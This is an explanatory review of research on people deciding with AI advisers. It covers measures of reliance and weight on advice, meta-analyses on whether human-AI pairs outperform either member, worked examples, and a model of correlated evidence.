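# How people and AI advisers make decisions together, and where reliance on the adviser goes wrong

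## The person, the AI adviser and the final decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system offers a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Examples include doctors using diagnostic software, lenders using credit scores, judges using bail predictions, and anyone acting on a chatbot's answer. An AI adviser is any AI system whose output a person may follow or reject.

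Organisations often keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons. They also hope that the person and the machine will catch each other's mistakes, but this is harder than it sounds. Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) that if the adviser is more accurate than the person, the person can improve simply by accepting all its advice. It is then unclear what the person contributes. A more demanding aim is for the two together to do better than either would alone. Pairs have achieved this in some experiments, but in others the AI would have done better by itself.

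Suppose a veterinary radiologist has to decide from a chest X-ray whether a dog's heart is enlarged. It looks normal to her, but a diagnostic tool that analyzed the same image puts the likelihood of enlargement at 72% and marks the finding with a red triangle. She can keep her reading, change it or ask a colleague, and whatever she enters becomes the diagnosis.

The case is invented, but its set-up comes from a real study. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, read 40 X-rays of dogs with such a tool. The radiologists judged which of 33 findings were present in each image, and the tool flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%.

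*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes decision-making with an AI adviser as a repeating cycle. A case arrives, the system suggests an action, and the person decides. The result depends on the decision, the best possible action and the resources used, such as time. Over many cycles, the person can learn when the suggestions are reliable. In radiology this is often difficult, because the true condition of a dog's heart may become known only weeks later or never.

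### The judge-advisor design and its two forms

Researchers studying AI advisers adopted a method from psychology called the judge-advisor system, which goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). One participant (the judge) makes the decision, and the other can only advise. In the usual experiment, the judge gives a first answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. In the AI studies, the adviser is an AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence in it. They then read an AI's prediction with a short explanation and predicted again.

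In a simpler form, the advice is on the screen from the start and the person answers once. The literature usually calls this form concurrent and the answer-first form sequential. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI. Twenty used the sequential form and four used the concurrent form, so at least two used both.

The X-ray example shows the reason for this preference. Suppose the tool flags an enlarged heart and the radiologist's only recorded answer is "enlarged". She may have changed her mind because of the flag, or she may have seen the enlargement herself. An answer recorded before she saw the flag would distinguish the two cases.

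Fogliato and colleagues tested both forms. Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the tool's output on 91% of findings when they saw it from the start and on 89% when they answered first. Nearly all the agreement in the answer-first group existed before the radiologists saw the output, so the 89% figure alone is weak evidence that they depended on the tool. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the output, and when their first diagnosis differed from the tool's, they switched about 5% of the time. Only 7% of the findings were present and the tool flagged 11%, so high agreement was likely even without advice, because the radiologists and the tool would both usually answer "absent".

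In the answer-first form, asking for a first answer can alter the final one. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the two orders in five studies. People who saw the advice before forming a view tended to adjust away from it, and their estimates ended up close to it less often than those of people who had answered first. The radiologists showed the opposite pattern, identifying 71% of flagged findings when the flags were visible from the start, against 65% in the answer-first group. The radiology study had only 19 participants, and estimating a number is a different task from making a yes-or-no diagnosis, so neither result settles which way the effect runs in general. Both give reason to doubt that people behave the same way in the two forms.

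The answer-first form also gives people a second look at the problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded the guesses of expert trivia teams before showing them suggestions from AI systems built on language models. They argue that this isolates the causal effect of the AI, but it does so only partly. In 5.5% of cases, the teams reached a correct answer that neither they nor the AI systems had given at first, so these answers came from something other than adopting a suggestion, perhaps the extra discussion. Separating the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look would require a control group that thinks again without any advice.

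People may well form a first answer even when nobody asks for it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had students estimate the calories in foods with the help of other people's estimates. Students who first wrote down their own estimate were off by 76.2 calories on average. In a second experiment, students who knew the food but gave no first estimate were off by 76.0. Students who saw a letter in place of the food's name, and so had only other people's estimates to go on, were off by only about 66. The most likely explanation is that students who knew the food formed their own estimate anyway, and that this reduced their use of the advice. However, the advisers were people, and the two nearly equal errors come from separate experiments.

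Most workplaces show the advice at once, because it saves time. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, found a way to estimate reliance there too. Their participants sorted blurred pictures into 16 categories, some with an image classifier's suggestions and some without. From the unaided pictures the researchers estimated each person's skill and each picture's difficulty, and so the probability *p* that this person would have got this picture right alone. Let *s* be the probability that someone who disagrees with the classifier switches to its answer. When the classifier is right, the final answer is right with probability

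p + (1 − p) × s

If a person would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% of the time when shown correct advice, then 0.6 + 0.4*s* = 0.8, where *s* is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the advice. Here *s* is 0.5, so the person switches in half of them. This method requires data on how people answer without advice, and the assumption that people of equal skill would answer alike.

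Tejeda and colleagues checked the result against a separate experiment in which people answered before seeing the advice. The patterns were similar, with more switching when people were unsure and the classifier was confident. Accuracy was also close. With the three classifiers, from worst to best, people reached 57%, 62% and 68% when they saw the advice from the start, and 56%, 61% and 65% when they answered first. Each group had only 20 or 25 people, which may be too few to detect a difference of a few points.

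Some limits apply to both forms. Steyvers and Kumar observe that many laboratory tasks carry low stakes, need little expertise and last a single session. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on novices and seven used a simulated AI. Simulation matters because an experimenter who scripts an adviser's mistakes usually places them without regard to what people find difficult, whereas a real system tends to make mistakes on some of the same cases as the person.

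### Weight on advice

Where answers are numbers, the answer-first form yields a simple measure of how far the advice moved someone. Weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person travels:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say the radiologist is measuring the width of the heart on the X-ray. Her first estimate is 100 millimetres, the tool gives 140, and she settles on 112. She has moved 12 of the 40 millimetres between her estimate and the tool's, so the weight she gave the advice is 12/40 = 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

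A weight of 0.3 is fairly typical of people who receive advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. People can give AI advice similar weight. In the forecasting experiment of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), they gave weights of 0.38 to a company's AI, 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert.

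The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the tool had said 102 and the radiologist had settled on 106, the weight would be 3, and if the tool had agreed with her exactly, the weight would be undefined. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* therefore leaves out cases with a gap of less than five units and sets ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. These steps are sensible, but the lower limit means that someone who moves away from the advice, as many of Rader and colleagues' participants did, counts as having ignored it.

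Averages also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.3 can come from a group in which everyone moves a little toward the advice, or from one in which three in ten people adopt it fully and the rest keep their own estimates. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's first experiment, people who had written down their own estimate left it unchanged in 52.5% of cases.

The right weight to give the tool's advice depends on how accurate the tool and the radiologist are and whether their errors are related. If they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, she should settle halfway between the two estimates. If the tool is far more accurate, she should move most of the way toward its estimate, and if it performs poorly on this breed, she should hardly move.

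### Trust, reliance and the result for the pair

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, namely how often or how far a person's final decision follows the advice. Trust and reliance don't always match. A radiologist with a low opinion of a tool may still follow it at the end of a long shift, while a colleague who praises it in the survey may never change a diagnosis because of it. Raees and Papangelis add a case in which people trust a system highly because it happens to agree with them. Questionnaire scores are therefore poor evidence about whether people follow the right advice.

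Overreliance means following advice more than is warranted, and underreliance means following it less than is warranted. Many studies count any accepted wrong advice as overreliance and any rejected correct advice as underreliance. This is convenient, but it judges the decision by its outcome. Suppose an AI tool is right about enlarged hearts 95 times in 100, and a radiologist who is unsure of her own reading defers to it. These studies would count her as overreliant in the five cases where the tool is wrong, even though deferring may have been her best policy.

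She needs discrimination, the ability to tell when the advice is better than her own judgement. With it, she can benefit even from an adviser that is less accurate than she is. Tejeda and colleagues' weakest classifier was less accurate than the participants, but it still raised their accuracy because they tended to take its answer when they were unsure and its confidence was high.

That result meets both standards researchers use to judge the pair. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity means that the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. The X-ray study did not meet the second standard, because the tool alone was right on 94% of findings, while the radiologists using it were right on 91% or 90%, depending on the form.

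An AI tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If the radiologist's tool is well calibrated, about 72 of every 100 findings it marks at 72% will be present. Fogliato and colleagues warned their participants that the tool's figures might not work this way. In the trivia tournament, when a team and an AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers picked the correct one hardly more often than chance.

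### From statistical formulas to chatbots

The question of what a person adds to a machine's prediction is older than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared the forecasts of trained clinicians with those of simple formulas that combined a few facts about each patient. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies Meehl reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. Training did not seem to help either, since research by the time of Ruscio (2000) had found professional background largely unrelated to the accuracy of such predictions.

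While Meehl compared people with formulas, engineers were having people and machines work together in control rooms and cockpits, where a different problem appeared. Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over most of the work and leaves the operator with the parts that nobody could automate, plus the tiring job of watching the machine. The operator gets less practice but has to step in at the hardest moments, and therefore needs more training than before. A radiologist whose tool handled every routine X-ray would be in the same position when an unusual one arrived.

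Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse", the forerunners of overreliance and underreliance. Seven years later, Lee and See used the same terms and asked what leads people to one or the other. They argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its user to understand fully. The X-ray tool is such a system, since its 72% is the average output of eight neural networks and no radiologist can retrace how they arrived at it. Lee and See's aim was appropriate reliance, so they considered more trust an improvement only when the machine warranted it.

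For most of the years since, the adviser in experiments was a classifier, a program that outputs a label and perhaps a confidence figure. Chatbots write out their advice, which can be fluent and confident but wrong, as *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* notes. Researchers have kept the older designs where they could. *Thinking Twice* (2026), for example, applies both forms to generative AI, using brain teasers. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, the researchers had to read the ChatGPT transcripts to find the final recommendation before they could check whether the student's answer matched it.

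Conversation also weakens the design's assumption that the advice stays the same whatever the person thinks. The X-ray tool shows 72% to every radiologist. A chatbot may give one reply to a radiologist who asks whether the heart is enlarged and a different reply to one who says it looks normal and asks for confirmation. In the second case, her first answer has already influenced the advice.

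## Measuring whether the pair beats its better member

The radiologists in the X-ray study did slightly worse with the tool than the tool did alone. To see how common this is, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). Each experiment scored people alone, an AI alone and people using the AI on the same task. Many tested several conditions or scored performance in several ways, so there were 370 comparisons.

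Some experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a standardised difference, Hedges' *g*:

g = (pair's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants, and the full formula adds a correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a lead of 5 points.

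The pairs did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On such a test, the pair would score about 6 points higher than the person and about 2 points lower than its better member. On average, the experiments showed augmentation without complementarity. An organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better to leave the whole task to whichever of the two did better alone.

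The complementarity results varied widely around that average. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation, and the rest reflects real differences between experiments. Those differences are more useful than the average to anyone designing such a system.

### Where pairs gained and where they lost

About 85% of the comparisons came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study, gives deepfake detection and medical diagnosis as examples. In decision tasks, the pairs did worse than their better member, with a *g* of −0.27. In creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, *g* was 0.19.

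The data don't support the press release's claim that creative pairs are often better than either member alone. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, and the confidence interval for their average effect runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero. The difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant, however. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts, such as filling in the details of a picture, that a person can hand to the AI. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then chooses between the two. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

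Relative skill made a larger difference. The pair beat its better member when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and fell short of it when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong found both results with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the pair did four points worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair beat its better member by nine points.

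Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that people tend to stay close to their own first answers, as the studies of weight on advice found. This habit lowers accuracy a lot when the AI's answers are better than theirs, and only a little when their own are better. It could explain why the pair did worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews. It can't explain why the pair beat its better member on bird pictures, because for that people must have followed the AI on many of the pictures it got right and ignored it on many of those it got wrong.

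### How far the average can be trusted

The meta-analysis includes only experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the pair, so it leaves out tasks that neither could do alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about other arrangements. The figure for augmentation may also be too high, because smaller studies reported larger gains over people alone, a common sign that unimpressive results went unpublished. The same tests showed no such sign for complementarity.

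In the *Peer Review Information* that *Nature Human Behaviour* released for the paper, one reviewer of an early version objected that average performance misses the main reason for keeping a person involved, which is fear of rare but serious errors. Suppose an AI reading 100 heart X-rays raises three false alarms and misses one failing heart, while a radiologist using it raises seven false alarms and misses nothing. The AI is more accurate, at 96% against 93%. But if a missed case does as much harm as twenty false alarms, the AI's errors do as much harm as 23 false alarms, compared with 7 for the pair. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point in the final paper and recommend scores that weight errors by the harm they do, but few of the experiments they pooled allow such scoring.

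Another objection concerns learning. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and elsewhere, attributes the pessimistic result to a lack of attention to what people learn. This is plausible for experiments that last one session. A participant who never finds out which suggestions were wrong has little chance to learn where the AI is weak.

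The AI systems were also old, mostly classifiers from before chatbots came into wide use. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Better AI systems or better experimental designs might have removed the loss, or the smaller set of studies might have been too noisy to detect it.

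### Results with newer systems

A follow-up suggests that the loss persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost all of them different from the earlier studies. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, close to the earlier figure) but worse than the better member (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 after the researchers removed eight outlying experiments).

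AI agents did most of the work, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A separate agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It also checked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Extraction errors are unlikely to explain the result, although different models can miss the same errors.

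A bigger weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, fewer than one in ten, included a score for the AI alone. Most studies of generative AI still measure only whether it helps people, and not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. The experiments that include the AI's score may differ from the rest. The synthesis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the systems in it are probably older than those now in use.

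Pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI divided the work, in line with the suggestion from 2024. But those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues made many such comparisons between experiments without correcting for how many they ran, and they treat the results as ideas to test.

Stronger AI makes complementarity harder to reach, because the pair has to beat a more accurate AI. If an AI is right on 80% of cases, a person has 20 errors in every hundred to catch. If it is right on 98%, the person has only two to catch and has to fix them without making as many new ones.

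Recent experiments show that a pair can still beat its better member, at least narrowly. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on debt cases. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Court staff must first check that the plaintiff's papers meet legal requirements, and they have about four minutes per case. Among 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, the researchers found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it altogether.

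Researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a language model several generations behind today's. For each requirement in a case, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and highlights the passages in the case files supporting its answer. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took 25.9% less time.

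| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Match between request and complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

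The pair led on six of the seven requirements, but it beat the assistant by only one to three points, a margin that Worledge and colleagues report was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that the assistant helped the students. Although the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, the evidence that they improved on the assistant is weak.

The case for the pair looks better if some errors matter more than others. In 18 of the reviews, the plaintiff had requested more money than the complaint allowed. Unaided students rejected 11 of these requests and students with the assistant rejected 17. The number of cases is small, but granting an excessive request is the kind of error the reviewer at *Nature Human Behaviour* had in mind.

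In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), the pair had a clearer lead. People and a language model each managed stock, and both could use the recommendation of a standard mathematical method. People who also saw the language model's decisions scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working separately, a gain of about 10%. Chance differences between participants are very unlikely to explain the gain. But the experiment used only three sequences of customer demand, so it is less clear how far the gain would carry over to others.

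### Finding where the points went

The three accuracy figures from the hotel-review task show that the pair was less accurate than the AI alone, but not why. People may have rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. The reviews may also have contained nothing that would have helped them tell good advice from bad. Separating these explanations requires examining the cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

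On 100 yes-or-no questions, a person alone gets 60 right and an AI gets 80 right. They disagree on 40, and the AI is right on 30 of those. When they work together, the person answers first, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. She can't tell which suggestions to trust, so she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees and follows the AI on 24 of the 40 disagreements, chosen at random.

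| First answers | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
| AI right, person wrong | 30 | 18 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 |

The AI is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, so on average she gets 18 correct answers from the 24 times she switches and 4 from the 16 times she keeps her own answer. With the 50 questions that both had right, she scores 72, 12 points better than she would alone and 8 points worse than the AI.

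Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that separate what happened in these disagreements. As Raees and Papangelis describe them, relative AI reliance covers the questions where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and gives the share on which she switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance covers those where she was right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share on which she kept her answer:

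relative AI reliance = 18/30 = 0.6

relative self-reliance = 4/10 = 0.4

An ideal decision-maker would score 1 on both. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 and 0, and someone who never does scores 0 and 1. Anyone who switches at random has scores that add up to 1, as here. A sum above 1 means that the person switches more readily when the AI is right than when it is wrong, so adding the scores is a quick check of whether someone can tell good advice from bad.

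Being slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong isn't always enough for complementarity. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, counted the outcomes in seven medical studies in which clinicians answered before seeing an AI's advice. In one, radiologists reading knee scans had a relative AI reliance of 46/284, or 0.16, and a relative self-reliance of 202/223, or 0.91. The sum, 1.07, is slightly above chance. Yet the radiologists were right 77% of the time with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

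Assuming the person changes her answer only when the AI disagrees, the pair's answers differ from the AI's only where she overrules it. Each correct overruling adds a point to the AI's score, and each mistaken one subtracts a point. In the 100-question example, she overrules the AI 16 times, rightly in 4 cases and wrongly in 12, so the AI's score of 80 becomes 80 + 4 − 12 = 72 for the pair. Starting instead from her own score of 60, the 24 times she accepts the AI's answer over hers give the same result, 60 + 18 − 6 = 72. Campagner and colleagues prove that, in general, under this assumption the pair beats both members exactly when her overrulings are right more often than wrong and her acceptances are too.

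Three of the seven studies showed complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. The knee radiologists, for example, overruled the AI 440 times and were wrong 238 times. By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, clinicians in all four studies overruled the AI in at least two-thirds of disagreements. This is evidence against their explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. When the AI is more accurate, it is right in most disagreements, so a clinician who overrules it without a good reason will usually be wrong.

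The three successes also need careful interpretation. In the largest gain, orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures reached 88% with the AI, compared with 79% on their own and 78% for the AI alone. In a study of ulcerative colitis, clinicians gave 70 more correct answers after seeing the AI's advice than before. A net 37 of these came from cases where their first answer had already matched the AI's, so a second look at the video probably explains more of the gain than the advice does.

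### Too little reliance or poor discrimination

In the 100-question example, the person could have done better by following the AI more often or by choosing better when to follow it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure separately how much each problem hurts performance. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and always chooses the one more likely to be right.

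They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's. Here it is 24/40, or 0.6. Three reference scores then frame the result of 72:

- The baseline is the score from always following the better member, which is 80.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the available information separates the cases perfectly, she picks the right answer in all 40 disagreements and scores 50 + 40 = 90.
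- The third is the best possible score at the person's own reliance level. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only 24 times would choose 24 of the 30 questions where it is right. She would keep her own answer on the other 16 and be right on 10 of them, for a score of 50 + 24 + 10 = 84.

Guo and colleagues measure losses against the distance between baseline and benchmark, which is the most that the pair could gain over its better member. In the example that is 10 points:

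reliance loss = (90 − 84) / 10 = 0.6

discrimination loss = (84 − 72) / 10 = 1.2

The two add up to 1.8 because the person's 72 is 18 points below the benchmark. Two-thirds of the shortfall comes from following the AI on the wrong questions and one-third from following it too rarely.

She shouldn't simply aim for the ideal decision-maker's reliance level, which is 30/40, or 0.75. If she followed the AI on 30 disagreements chosen at random, she would score only 75. Someone who can't tell when the AI is right does best by following it every time, which gives 80. The right amount of reliance therefore depends on how well a person can tell when the AI is right, and advice to "trust the AI more" or "trust it less" can be wrong for someone who is better or worse at this.

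The benchmark depends on what the person could have known. Suppose nothing in the questions, her own confidence or the AI's output hints at who is right. Then she can't tell the disagreements apart, and the AI has a 75% chance of being right in each. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI all 40 times and scores 80, so the benchmark equals the baseline and complementarity is impossible. The two ratios are undefined because they would divide by zero, but the shortfall can still be broken down in points. The best expected score at a reliance level of 0.6 is now 72, which is what the person got. Although her behavior and score are the same as before, the whole 8-point shortfall now comes from following the AI too rarely, and none of it from poor discrimination.

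Most real tasks probably lie between the two. Say 12 of the 40 disagreements involve a regional expression that the AI often misreads, and the person is right on 8 of those 12. The AI is right on 26 of the other 28. If she keeps her own answer whenever she sees such an expression and otherwise follows the AI, she will score 50 + 8 + 26 = 84. To beat the AI, she needs only to recognise a group of cases where she is more likely to be right than it is. This requires the AI to make some mistakes that she doesn't, which is less likely if both rely on the same evidence. If the AI had been right on every question that she got right, even perfect information would not have raised her score above 80.

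### When one result counts as both overreliance and underreliance

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual way of counting overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice) leads to contradictions, as the 100-question example illustrates.

The person scored 72 while the AI alone scored 80. She would have gained 8 points by always following it, which suggests underreliance. The usual way of counting errors suggests overreliance instead. The AI was wrong on 20 questions, and her final answer matched its wrong answer on 16 of them, an overreliance rate of 80%. It was right on 80 questions and she rejected its answer on 12, an underreliance rate of 15%. A designer looking at these rates would try to make her more sceptical of the AI, but her score would fall if she became more sceptical without getting better at choosing which answers to reject.

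The contradiction arises because the usual count scores each decision by its outcome and doesn't account for how much was at stake in the choice. If a person and an AI are almost equally likely to be right, choosing the worse one makes little difference on average, but it counts as much as choosing a guess over a near-certainty. Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing expected scores.

They also applied their method to three published experiments. In a hotel-review study by Lai and Tan (2019), the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from the participants' judgements. Hardly any design could therefore have produced complementarity, though the experiment could still show which displays brought people closer to the AI. Telling participants the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as showing them a coloured map of influential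 words, but less discrimination loss.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) had avoided that problem by giving people an AI about as accurate as they were. On questions from a law school entrance exam, people working with the AI did outperform both people alone and the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations didn't help because they led people to accept too much wrong advice. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI somewhat more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the remaining gap to the benchmark came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so general warnings about its accuracy would have helped little.

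In the third experiment, by Fogliato and two colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original analysis found no clear difference between people who saw the AI's prediction from the start and those who made their own prediction first. Guo and colleagues found that answering first brought reliance closer to the right level but slightly worsened discrimination. These effects partly offset each other, which comparing accuracy alone would not show.

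A measured discrimination loss may be overstated. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, there are no identical cases from which to estimate how often the AI is right. For their main results, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same answers they then used to score her, so she had the benefit of hindsight. The benchmark of 90 in the example has the same weakness, because a person who fell short of it may have missed clues or may have had none to find. As a check, the researchers grouped similar cases and told the ideal decision-maker only which group each case belonged to. This lowers the benchmark, but they report that their conclusions held.

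### Many measures for the same answers

Most studies don't use this framework. Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 studies by how each defines appropriate reliance. Ten use the usual count of how often people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. Another ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Two follow Cabitza and colleagues, who name each of the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer.

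The same behaviour can get a different label under each. Suppose a person starts with the wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct one. This is appropriate reliance in the usual count, correct AI reliance for Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" in Cabitza's scheme. If the person and the AI give the same wrong answer and she keeps it, the usual count includes this as overreliance, although she chose that answer before seeing any advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out. In the 100-question example, they make up 10 of the 16 cases counted as overreliance.

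The table applies the common measures to that example and shows how many studies Raees and Papangelis found that used each one. Some studies used several.

| Measure | What it counts | Result in the example | Studies using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answers that are right | 72/100 = 72% | 16 |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice accepted | 16/20 = 80% | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | Own errors corrected by switching to the AI | 18/30 = 60% | 10 |
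| Relative self-reliance | Own correct answers kept against wrong advice | 4/10 = 40% | 9 |
| Underreliance | Correct advice rejected | 12/80 = 15% | 8 |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's | 84/100 = 84% | 8 |
| Switching | First answers changed after advice | 24/100 = 24% | 8 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right answers where the two first differed | 22/40 = 55% | 5 |

A paper could describe this person as very dependent on the AI if it reported only the 84% agreement, or as making good use of it if it reported only the 15% underreliance. None of the figures in the table shows that she would have scored 80 by following the AI every time. To see that, readers need the AI's own accuracy, which most of the comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* lacked.

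Much of this confusion would disappear if researchers published the counts for all eight combinations, as Campagner and colleagues did for the medical studies. Readers could then compute every measure in the table, along with the scores of the person and the AI alone. To compute the benchmark, they would also need to know what people could see when they decided. Experiments that show the advice from the start, such as the court study, can't supply the eight counts directly because they record no first answer.

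## Combining two judgements that share evidence

A radiologist starts out thinking that an enlarged heart and a normal one are equally likely. The X-ray leads her to put the chance of enlargement at 72%, and her tool then shows 72% as well. How sure she should be now depends on where the tool's figure came from. If it rests on separate evidence, she should be more confident. Odds of 72 to 28 are about 2.6 to 1, and because she started with even odds, the odds from two independent sources multiply, giving 6.6 to 1, or 87%. If the tool relied on the same features of the image as she did, its figure adds nothing and her estimate should stay at 72%.

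Someone who moves to 87% in that situation shows correlation neglect, treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Amine Bennouna of Northwestern University, who has helped to model the problem, compares it to an echo chamber. The comparison fits the radiologist's confidence better than her accuracy, because she and the tool already agree, so counting the evidence twice makes her too sure without changing her diagnosis. Correlation neglect can lower her accuracy only when the two disagree.

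### Cues, capability and overlap

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this happens. In their model, a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. The evidence consists of cues, small independent pieces of information such as the width of the heart's shadow. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may have some in common.

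A cue's log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly it favours one answer. If a shadow this wide is three times as common in dogs with enlarged hearts as in other dogs, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is about 1.1. The logarithm is negative for a cue that favours "normal". Multiplying ratios corresponds to adding their logarithms, so the person's total evidence is the sum of the logarithms for her cues, and the AI's is the sum for its cues. Each answers "enlarged" when the total is above zero.

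Cues are noisy, so a total can point the wrong way. Kong and colleagues assume that each cue follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A total then has an average of τ in the direction of the right answer and a standard deviation of √(2τ). They call τ the capability, and it grows with the number and quality of the cues. The average lies τ/√(2τ), or √(τ/2), standard deviations on the right side of zero, so

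accuracy alone = Φ(√(τ/2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than x standard deviations above its average. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%.

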